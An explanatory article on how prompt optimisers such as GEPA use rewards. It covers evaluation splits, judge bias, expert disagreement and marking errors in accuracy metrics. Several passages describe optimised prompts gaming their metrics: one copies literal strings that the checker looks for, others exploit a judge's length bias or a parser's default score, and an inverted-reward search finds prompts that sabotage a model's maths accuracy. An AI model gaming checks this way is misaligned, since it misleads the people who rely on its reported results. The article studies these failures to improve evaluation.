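# Choosing a Reward for Prompt Optimisation: Accuracy on Held-Out Items and Scalar Scorers for Open-Ended Value Judgements

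## How a prompt optimiser uses its reward

A prompt is the set of instructions that a language model receives along with a task. Small changes in its wording can greatly change the model's performance. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. With no instruction, the model solved 34.0% of the test problems. It solved 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Few people would guess the difference between these two prompts' results from reading them, which is a good reason to have a program search for prompts.

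A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes new versions of a prompt, scores them and keeps the better ones. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. The score it tries to raise is its reward. The program has no other definition of "better", so the prompt will drift towards whatever the reward favours.

### The loop and its objective

A prompt optimiser needs a starting prompt, a task model that does the work under the prompt, a proposer (a second language model, or the same one in another role) that writes new versions of the prompt, a reward, and a rule for choosing which versions to keep. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits the published methods into one cycle. The optimiser generates candidate prompts, scores them on a set of items, drops the weak ones and repeats, for a fixed number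 of rounds or until the score stops rising. It then returns the highest-scoring prompt.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the objective formally. Let x be the input of an item and m the data needed to mark it, such as a known answer, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or a set of tests for a piece of code. Under the prompt π the task model turns x into an output Φ(x; π). A metric μ takes the output and m and gives a number between 0 and 1. With the weights fixed, the optimiser looks for

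π* = argmax over π of E[ μ(Φ(x; π), m) ], with (x, m) drawn from T

where T is the task distribution, roughly the whole stream of items that the prompt will meet in use, and E is the expected value over it.

Nobody can compute that expectation, so the optimiser averages μ over a few dozen or a few hundred items. This small sample stands in for T, and μ, the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, which is the quality that someone actually wanted. Either substitution can fail without the other. The optimiser also has a budget of rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the task model on one item plus the marking of the output.

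### Three sets of items

In a careful run, the experimenter divides the items into three sets. The proposer may read the items in the feedback set, along with the outputs and their scores. The optimiser chooses which prompt to keep using scores on the selection set, whose contents the proposer never sees. The experimenter uses the test set only after the search is over, to score the chosen prompt.

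Papers usually call these training, validation and test data, but the labels don't reliably match the roles. Chen (2026) points out in *Simplicity Goes Far* that StablePrompt, an optimiser that trains its proposer by reinforcement learning, takes its example items from the "validation" data and scores candidates on the "training" data. "Held-out" is even less clear, because it can mean either the validation or the test set. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) use it both for the selection set on which one optimiser accepted or refused 20 successive edits and for the 500 test questions that the optimiser never used. The proposer saw neither set, but a prompt that wins on the selection set does so partly because those items happened to suit it, so its score there tends to be too high. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond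 Aggregate Accuracy*, measured an average gain of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items.

A set labelled as a test set can still be used to select prompts. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) report the best test score among the several prompts that survive their search, which involves a small amount of selection on the test set.

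### Scores and critiques

Some early optimisers gave the proposer little information. In APE, introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), the proposer receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and generates instructions that might produce them. The program scores each instruction, by accuracy or by the probability that the task model assigns to the right answer, and keeps the best. OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, feeds scores back to the proposer, which receives earlier prompts in ascending order of accuracy, plus a few sample items, and generates prompts meant to score higher. The proposer can compare the prompts' scores but gets no explanation of the differences.

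Other methods also give the optimiser a reason for the errors. ProTeGi, published by Pryzant and colleagues a few months before OPRO, runs the current prompt on a batch of items, collects the errors, and asks a language model what in the prompt could have caused them. A second call edits the prompt to fix the fault. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to chains of model calls, passing written criticism backwards from the final evaluation to each earlier step. Its objective can be a plain-language instruction to a model to evaluate the output, in which case the model acts as a judge and supplies both the verdict and the criticism.

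### GEPA step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), the optimiser of Agrawal and colleagues, joins written critiques to a pool of competing prompts. It can handle systems with several prompts, say one for writing search queries and one for summarising what the search finds. It first scores the starting prompts on every item of the selection set. Then it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

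1. Pick a parent from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to rewrite, taking them in rotation.
2. Run the parent on a minibatch from the feedback set. The published runs used three items.
3. Mark each output with a feedback function, which returns the number μ and a written account of how the marking went.
4. Give the proposer the current prompt, the record of the run, the scores and the written feedback, and have it write a new prompt. Its standing instructions ask it to carry over niche, domain-specific facts.
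5. Run the new prompt on the same minibatch, and discard it unless the average score improves.
6. Score a survivor on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

At the end GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA's main novelty is its feedback function. Most scoring procedures produce useful text and then discard it. When a program fails to compile, for example, the compiler prints an error message, but only the score of zero is kept. GEPA passes that text to the proposer. For HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the system found and those it still lacks. For IFBench, which tests obedience to constraints such as answering only yes or no, it lists which constraints the response met and which it broke. People can also write explanations of their ratings for the proposer to read alongside the score.

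The minibatch gate in step 5 takes little compute, but it is a rough test. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes it as requiring the new prompt to score strictly higher than its parent on the same batch. With three items marked right or wrong, one extra correct answer is enough to pass, and no new prompt can pass if the parent got all three right.

To choose a parent, GEPA finds the best score that any candidate has reached on each selection item and notes which candidates reached it. It removes any candidate that is dominated, meaning that another does at least as well on every item and better on some. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of items on which each candidate is best or tied for best. Suppose prompt A solves items 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only item 4, and prompt C solves items 1 and 2. A dominates C, so C is removed.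 A leads on three items and B on one, so A is chosen with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A rule that always chose the candidate with the best average would never choose B, so the search couldn't build on whatever in B's wording solved item 4. In a comparison on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, using the same metric for both rules, Agrawal and colleagues found an average gain of 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and 6.1 when the search always extended the best candidate.

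Giummarra and colleagues traced one full GEPA run on competition maths problems from the MATH-500 set, with minibatches of five. The selection score combined accuracy, correct format and successful completion. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859. The first rewrite, with instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, scored 0.868. A rewrite of that prompt added a convention for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about the subject, and scored 0.919. Two further proposals failed the gate. A last one scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it had the best score on some items, but GEPA returned the 0.919 prompt. Much of that prompt is about the answer format that the marking program accepts.

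### Three points of entry for an error

GEPA uses the reward to shape what the proposer reads, to decide which candidates survive (at the gate and again when it chooses parents), and to pick the final prompt, so an error in the reward affects all three steps.

A prompt comes to exploit a judge through the judge's consistent biases. If a scorer marks long answers too generously, for example, the proposer sees high scores next to long answers and writes an instruction to be thorough. The new prompt produces longer answers, so it passes the gate. It then receives the same unearned marks across the selection set and ranks first. Random marking errors tend to average out because the selection set contains different items and many more of them, but a consistent bias remains because the same μ scores every item.

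Written feedback widens the first entry point because it can carry details of the marking straight into the prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the prompt grew from 5 lines to 195. One of the added "lessons" listed literal strings that the checking program looks for in the output of a statistics package, which helps with very little beyond that check.

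A prompt optimiser can pursue a bad target as effectively as a good one. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the loop with the reward inverted, to find prompts that made a model fail while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the answer-format rule with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 76% to 10%.

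### What GEPA achieved

The main experiments of Agrawal and colleagues covered six tasks and two models. The table gives test scores before and after optimisation.

| Task | What the metric checks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | Known answer | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| IFBench | Constraints a program can verify | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
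| HoVer | Retrieval of the known relevant documents | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
| PUPA (answering queries without leaking private details) | Response quality combined with leakage | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Known answer | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | Known answer | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Average | | 45.2 → 54.9 | 53.0 → 65.2 |

On Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, on every task except AIME. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates on the selection set and comparatively few to produce feedback.

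Five of the six metrics are deterministic checks against something known in advance. Only PUPA's includes a judgement of how good a response is, so these results are mostly evidence about optimising against answer keys and fixed checks. The gains are also uneven, with HotpotQA and PUPA accounting for nearly two-thirds of the average gain on GPT-4.1 Mini. The AIME test has 30 questions, each asked five times, and Qwen's gain there is seven more correct responses out of 150.

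Later replications found gains that depend heavily on the task. Chen reran GEPA once on each of the six benchmarks. On GPT-4.1 Mini the average rose from 50.2 to 61.1, with a gain of 29 points on HotpotQA but under 2 on IFBench. A simple APE-style control, which proposes prompts from random examples and keeps the top scorer, also reached 61.1, with fewer than half the rollouts. It did better than GEPA on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA and worse on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. On some tasks, then, selecting prompts by reward produces most of the gain and the critiques add little. Small differences in these single runs mean little, though, because scores vary between runs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, repeated GEPA with up to three random seeds and found standard deviations of 4 to 5 points on the noisier tasks.

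Giummarra and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and found gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points on MATH-500 but none on HotpotQA, where the Qwen run returned the starting prompt. Their version of HotpotQA supplied the paragraphs instead of making the system search for them, and both models already scored above 0.81 on word overlap with the known answers, so there was less room to improve than in the original experiment. A good handwritten prompt can also be hard to beat. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed step-by-step prompt scored 70.0% without any optimisation, higher than every reflective optimiser in the comparison.

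### The kinds of score in use

The loop does not specify μ. In the survey by Ramnath and colleagues, the most common choice is task accuracy, which means exact accuracy for classification and multiple-choice questions, and successful execution for code. The survey also classes measures such as BLEU and ROUGE as task accuracy. These count the words and phrases that a summary or translation shares with a reference text, which is a much looser test than matching a known answer.

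Other optimisers use a reward model, which is trained to predict quality. One in the survey takes a question and a prompt and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Two further scores come from the task model's output probabilities. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and one method adds it to accuracy to favour prompts that yield varied answers. Both scores require access to the output probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

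The last two kinds are feedback from language models and feedback from people. Human feedback can be as simple as a choice between two outputs, and one method in the survey uses only such preferences, with no numeric score. The survey lists model feedback separately from numeric scores because it is usually text. But a judge can give a grade and the reasons for it in one reply, and the same misjudgement can then affect both the advice the proposer receives and the score the selection rule uses.

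## Deciding what kind of reward a task allows

Most tasks allow only some of these kinds of score. To find out which, it helps to ask the questions below in order and stop at the first yes. Each step down the list leaves more of the marking to judgement, so a prompt can more easily score well without producing good work.

1. Is there an answer known in advance? A maths problem has one, and so does a multiple-choice question. The reward can then be exact accuracy, the share of outputs that match.
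2. Can a program check the output? Thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, so no answer key could hold them all, but a set of tests will accept any that works. The reward is the share of outputs that pass.
3. Would informed people agree on a label? No fixed rule decides whether a customer's message is a complaint, but staff who know the business may well sort the messages the same way. Their labels can then serve as the answer key.
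4. Can they at least say which of two outputs is better? Two teachers may give an essay different marks and still agree that it beats the one beside it. Their choices can train a reward model or test a judge.
5. If none of these holds, whose standard should the scorer represent? There is no common verdict left to approximate, so somebody has to decide whose preferences count and write them down.

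Many tasks combine criteria that a program can check with criteria that need a judge. For a summary, a program can check the length and whether every figure appears in the source, so the judge only has to grade readability.

To learn whether people agree, have at least two of them mark the same items without conferring. Their raw agreement understates the quality of the labels. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, one of them right, and that each person independently finds the right one with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

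a = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 82% corresponds to p = 0.9, and agreement of 68% to p = 0.8. With 68% agreement, a prompt that always produced the right label would score only 80% against one person's labels. The formula assumes that a right label exists. If people disagree because they want different things, p has no meaning and the task belongs further down the list.

### Noise and systematic error

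Rewards lower on the list have one advantage, which is that an average of scores on a scale is often steadier than an average of right-or-wrong marks over the same items. Each right-or-wrong mark is a 1 or a 0, so a few lucky items can move the average a lot. Scores on a scale change in smaller steps.

When an optimiser compares a new prompt with an old one, the difference it measures has three parts:

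measured difference = Δ + b + e

Δ is the true gain. The systematic error b is the amount by which the scorer favours the new prompt's outputs for reasons unrelated to their quality. The noise e averages zero and has a standard error of s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in score. Using four times as many items halves the standard error but does not change b. A scorer that gives every output 10 points too many has a b of zero, because the excess cancels when one prompt's score is subtracted from the other's.

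Suppose, for illustration, that the new prompt is truly better by 3 points. Subtracting the old prompt's mark from the new one's gives 1, 0 or −1 for each item. These differences have a variance of roughly 0.1 if only the new prompt solves 6 or 7 items in every 100 and only the old one solves 3 or 4. On 100 items, the standard error of the accuracy comparison is then √(0.1/100) = 0.032, or 3.2 points, which is larger than the gain.

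Now suppose that a scalar scorer has a standard error of only 1.5 points on the same 100 items, but gives long answers 5 points more than they deserve. If the old prompt's answers are long and the new prompt's are short, the scorer will show an average difference of 3 − 5 = −2 points, favouring the worse prompt. If the noise is roughly normal, the chances of a correct choice are as follows.

| Items | Standard error, accuracy | Chance that the better prompt wins on accuracy | Standard error, scorer | Chance that the better prompt wins on the scorer |
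|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 83% | 1.5 | 9% |
| 400 | 1.6 | 97% | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | over 99.9% | 0.4 | under 0.01% |

With more items the accuracy comparison becomes reliable, while the scorer becomes almost certain to pick the worse prompt.

The scorer's precision is still useful. If both prompts produced answers of the same length, b would be zero and the scorer would pick the better prompt 98% of the time on 100 items. Matching that with accuracy would take about 440 items. In this example the scorer is the better choice if its bias against the better prompt is below about 1.6 points. That threshold is the same for any number of items, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

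You can estimate the noise from the scores alone, but estimating the bias b requires an independent measure, such as having people compare a sample of outputs without knowing which prompt produced each one. Accuracy is also biased when the answer key is wrong or the matching is too strict. Under either reward, picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score.

### One value judgement, several rewards

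Choosing the better of two research proposals is a task with no obvious answer key. The prompt contains instructions for judging proposals, and the optimiser needs a number that rises when the task model judges them better.

One option is to turn the judgement into a label. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,099 real research proposals, to test whether models can tell if a proposal's method is viable before anyone spends money on it. The labels come from reviewers' assessments, and 327 of the proposals also have judgements from experts who saw only the proposal. With labels like these, the reward is accuracy, which takes little compute and doesn't rise when an answer is more eloquent.

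A label omits the degree of merit, the reasons and the dissent. Suppose seven of ten reviewers call a method sound and the other three see a serious flaw. The majority label is "sound", so a prompt that leads the model to notice the flaw scores zero, the same as a prompt that leads it to misread the proposal. If the three were right, or even just reasonable, the optimiser will tend to discard the instruction that made the model look for such flaws. Scoring the model's stated probability against the share of reviewers who approved would keep some of the dissent, but it requires several reviewers for every proposal.

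A second option is a direct comparison. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scored models by how often they picked the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then graded them, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs.

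A comparison is easier to make than an absolute grade, but it doesn't show whether either proposal is worth carrying out. The two-point rule also removes close calls, so the prompt is never tuned on them. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by as much as 25 percentage points, so each pair has to be run in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls.

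The task model could instead write a reasoned assessment of the two proposals, which a judge then grades. This keeps the reasons and leaves room for a well-argued minority view. But the judge must still determine whether the assessment is right, which was the original problem, and it may well score a fluent argument for the worse proposal above a blunt argument for the better one.

The models' reasons are still useful because they can reveal shortcuts that an accuracy score does not detect. Baig and colleagues had the models justify each choice in about 100 words. Models that had received examples of the researchers' preferences often relied on rules of thumb, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. An accuracy score gives this shortcut full marks whenever it leads to the preferred proposal, and a prompt optimiser would keep a prompt that encouraged it.

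Doing the research and measuring the result can also avoid opinion almost entirely. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. Its score depends on how much computation it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5, which Baig and colleagues did not test, needed less than half as much computation as the experts (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result is much more favourable to models' research judgement than those in *TASTE*, but Sherburn set the problems in advance, so it does not show whether a model can tell which problem deserves the effort.

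Such an outcome measure usually takes too much compute to serve as a reward for a prompt optimiser. One *TasteVal* run may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The shortest of the GEPA runs described earlier used 1,839 rollouts, which at 40 hours each would take about 74,000 chip-hours.

### How far experts and models agree on proposals

Before any discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which of two answers to the same research question was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It rose clearly only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, reaching 68% in those cases, which made up just 65 of 353 comparisons. Adding the two-point rule raised agreement to 83%, on 18 pairs.

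For the finished benchmark, which mostly compares proposals written for different questions, Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. By the formula given earlier, a perfect prompt would then score at most about 87%. Both figures apply only to the minority of cases that passed the filters. Researchers may agree very little about a typical pair of proposals, which would leave little agreement for a reward to capture.

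Models did worse than the researchers. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, and the weakest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, and the pairs are not fully independent because they share proposals. Fable 5 was the only model whose performance could be distinguished from guessing, and the margin was narrow.

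One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and had no web search. The published timings support the ten-minute figure, and Fable 5's 12-point gain from extra effort suggests that models can benefit from more reasoning. But Fable 5 was the only model whose accuracy improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when grading them one at a time, so more effort would not obviously solve the problem for the other models.

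Agreement of 60% is a weak basis for a reward. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a new prompt's outputs are truly better than the old one's in 60% of pairs, and that a judge picks the better output 60% of the time, with random errors. The new prompt will win 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the comparisons. Detecting the improvement at two standard errors would take about 2,500 pairs, compared with about 100 with a perfect judge.

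Real errors aren't random either. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though the sample was only 18 pairs. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward, optimising a proposal-writing prompt would probably produce proposals that echo the question.

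Recordings of the researchers' discussions show why a majority label can mislead. Baig and colleagues traced 37% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, which more care could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and the remaining 19% had other causes. Averaging over more people works well against misreading, but when people differ in their expectations or priorities, it only records which view was more common in a group of ten.

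### Preferences without a common standard

Everyday requests raise the same difficulty with less at stake. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers to their own questions. They kept creative and practical requests that did not require technical accuracy, and tested how well seven reward models predicted the users' choices. The models' average accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 68.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the seven scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models that puts more weight on correctness.

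The low ceiling seems to come largely from the preferences themselves. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them, although users had named a winner in nearly four-fifths of the full set. Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest criteria that might lead someone to prefer each answer. When they sorted the criteria into two clusters, the clusters were unrelated to which answers had won. Some users wanted long, detailed answers and others wanted short, direct ones, so no single scorer can match both preferences.

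When given the criteria along with the two answers, GPT-4.1 picked the answer that fitted them 92% of the time, and a small reward model trained for the purpose reached 97%. These figures are somewhat inflated because GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at the same two answers. Even so, they suggest that models are much better at applying a stated standard than at guessing an unstated one.

Judges differ from one another in much the same way users do. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate what a judge perceives in two responses from what it prioritises. They had 21 language models compare the responses in 50,013 pairs, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent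 answer found the first more insightful. Across the collection, two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

That average somewhat overstates agreement because it leaves out two judges with a severe position bias and every comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. An answer key or a program can sometimes check the last two, which is a good reason to use one instead of a judge wherever possible.

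To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight to each attribute so that the weighted sum predicts the judge's overall choice:

Pr(judge prefers response A) ≈ σ(c + w · d)

Here d records which response has more of each attribute, w holds the 87 weights, c is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each judge's weights were nearly the same on different halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Anyone who uses an existing judge also adopts its weighting of these attributes, usually without having seen it.

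The weights can also be set deliberately. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements fixed and refitted the weights to the labels of a target dataset. Average agreement with unseen labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved, though on average they still disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels. The gain was 4.0 points when one dataset, whose labels were easy to predict from differences in style, was left out. With 256 labels per dataset, refitting beat fine-tuning on the same labels on the four judges tested. It also beat a written rubric with the same six criteria on three of those judges and tied on the other, probably because a list of criteria doesn't specify what to do when they conflict.

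Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tended to be the longer one in the Nectar dataset and the shorter one in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K. The scorer in the earlier example favoured long answers by 5 points, which is an error only under a standard that gives length no value of its own. Where people hold different standards, nobody can measure b until someone chooses one.

### The rewards compared

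The ratings in this table are rough, and a badly built reward of any type can do worse than its ratings. The time needed for expert labels is based on *TASTE*, where grading and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced 92 usable pairs.

| Reward | Cost | Noise | Main systematic error | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy against known answers | Low once the key exists | High on small sets | Wrong keys, over-strict matching | Low, mostly through answer format |
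| Program check | Effort to write the check, then low | High on small sets | Qualities that the check omits | Moderate, by meeting the check's literal conditions |
| Accuracy against expert labels | About an hour of expert time per usable pair | High, from small sets and disagreement | Labellers' habits, lost dissent | Moderate, by learning those habits |
| Pairwise choice by a judge | Two model calls per pair, one for each order | Moderate | Order, length, the judge's priorities | High |
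| Graded score from a reward model, judge or rubric | One or a few model calls per output | Often low | Length, style, the scorer's priorities | High |
| Measured outcome, as in *TasteVal* | Up to 40 chip-hours per run | High, with few tasks | Whatever the outcome does not capture | Low if the measurement is sound |

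## Building an accuracy reward that measures the task

Exact accuracy is harder to exploit than the other rewards, but only if the program that marks the outputs works properly. That program has to find the answer in the model's output, put it into a standard form, compare it with the key, decide whether a near miss gets partial credit, and handle outputs that contain no answer. Only the comparison is exact, so whether a match means that the model did the task well depends on the other steps and on the key.

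### Finding the answer

Models rarely reply with a bare answer, so the program needs a rule for finding the answer in the reply. For maths problems, the usual rules take the last number or the contents of the last box, which a typesetting command draws around the final result. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives a GSM8K case in which the model stated the correct answer, 91, in a sentence that also contained the number 10. The program took the 10 and marked the reply wrong. After the optimiser added an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end of the response, the program gave credit for the same problem, which the model could already solve.

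*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic marking, reports that changing the extraction rule alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. That is about as much as GEPA's average gain on Qwen3 8B.

A change in output format can also break the scoring program. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes failures from several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One rewritten prompt asked for a list of findings, where the old one had asked for a single object in JSON, a text format for structured data. The model returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring script was written for a single object and crashed. Such a crash either halts the run or gives the new prompt a score of 0%, which leads the optimiser to discard a good prompt.

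### Comparing the answer with the key

For short text answers, most programs first normalise the output and the reference answers by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Exact match is then 1 if the normalised output equals any of the normalised references, and 0 otherwise.

Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose that the output has p words, the reference has r, and they share k. Precision is k/p, recall is k/r, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

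F1 = 2k / (p + r)

Token overlap, or Jaccard similarity, divides the shared words by all the different words in the two strings. If neither string repeats a word,

J = k / (p + r − k)

A threshold turns J into a pass or a fail, for example a pass at 0.50 or more.

For example, the question "When must the customer pay?" might have the reference answer "within 30 days of receiving the invoice", which has six words after normalisation.

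| Output | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Overlap J | Result at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at most 30 days after the invoice arrives" | Yes | 0 | 6/13 = 0.46 | 3/10 = 0.30 | Fail |
| "within 90 days of receiving the invoice" | No | 0 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Pass |

The correct answer fails all three metrics, but the wrong one fails only exact match, because F1 and overlap give "30" the same weight as any other word.

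Adding more reference answers helps less than you might expect. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, give an example from the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0 with three references that differ only in where they start and stop, so a correct paraphrase still scores zero. They also ran two models on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match, by 86.66 to 85.21, but Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67 when a judge gave credit for answers that meant the same as a reference. Nobody checked the judge's decisions, so this doesn't settle which model reads better, but it does show that a lead of a point or two on exact match can be a matter of wording. Prompt optimisers often choose between candidates whose scores are that close.

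Wahi's compliance checks used the 0.50 overlap threshold to grade passages that models extracted from contracts. The models often quoted only the sentence that mattered, or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, as human reviewers also do. When an output contains only words from the reference, J equals the share of the reference that it covers, so an exact quotation of the important 40% scores 0.40 and fails. A prompt can therefore score higher by making the model copy more boilerplate.

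Mathematical notation causes similar trouble. Gupta and Joshi report that answers accepted by rule-based maths checkers are correct at least 99% of the time, but that the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they recognise 35% to 58%. *TinyV* (2025) lists trivial causes, such as a stray space in "f(x) = 2 x" and a plus sign in front of infinity. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of answers already certified as equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because the problems that only those models can solve tend to have answers that the rules misjudge.

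A grader that gives partial credit can still score a correct answer as zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rope-tension problem where the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the benchmark's grader counts the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, and it gave zero on both its strict and partial-credit scales. Physicists then audited 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol on three benchmarks and traced 148 of them to the grader or to a faulty question or key. The audit covered only questions on which every attempt had scored as wrong, so we can infer little from it about the error rate across a whole benchmark. But a proposer such as GEPA's reads failures most closely, so with a strong model and a poor grader, most of what it learns could be about the grader.

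### How marking errors affect the choice of prompt

Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct answers that the program rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true accuracy

If two prompts have the same ρ⁻ and the same ρ⁺, the errors shrink the measured gap between them but don't change which is ahead, as long as ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ add up to less than 1. With ρ⁻ at 10% and ρ⁺ at zero, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.5.

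The order of two prompts can change when the rates depend on the prompt. Suppose one prompt yields 80% correct answers, of which the program recognises 90%, and another yields 76% correct answers, of which it recognises 99%. If the program accepts no wrong answers, the first scores 72% and the second 75.2%, so the optimiser keeps the worse prompt. This is the systematic error b from the previous section.

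A looser comparison reduces ρ⁻ but usually raises ρ⁺. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected a correct formula because the model had put it in a box. OpenAI's o3 model, used as the checker, accepted the formula but also gave credit for an answer that contained only part of the required set. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark for speech transcription, measured both effects. Its normalisation by language model reconciled 49.3% of the transcripts that differed from the reference as written, compared with 23.2% for a standard set of rules. On a sample that people had rated, it also rewrote 12 of 263 significant errors (4.6%) into the correct text. That loss may be acceptable in a benchmark, but it is riskier under an optimiser, because a prompt that produces more errors of the forgiven type isn't penalised for them.

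One compromise is to run the strict rules first and send only the rejected answers to a small model, as *TinyV* does. The model can recover correct answers that the rules missed, but any wrong answer it accepts counts as correct.

### When there is no answer to mark

One of the failures Wahi reports came from an error handler. An optimiser was rewriting a model's instructions for rating code from 1 to 5, and the reward was the mean absolute error against a set of reference scores, so lower was better. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the model returned prose without any ratings, and the parser caught the errors and silently entered a 3 for every score. Most reference scores were closer to 3 than the original ratings were, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser therefore promoted the prompt without a rubric, and only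 a human audit caught the mistake.

A missing answer should therefore get the worst possible score, which for accuracy is zero. For an error measure, zero would be perfect, so a missing answer should get the largest error the scale allows. It also helps to compute what a constant answer would score before optimising anything. Here a constant 3 scored 0.92, so the original prompt did worse than a program that ignored the code.

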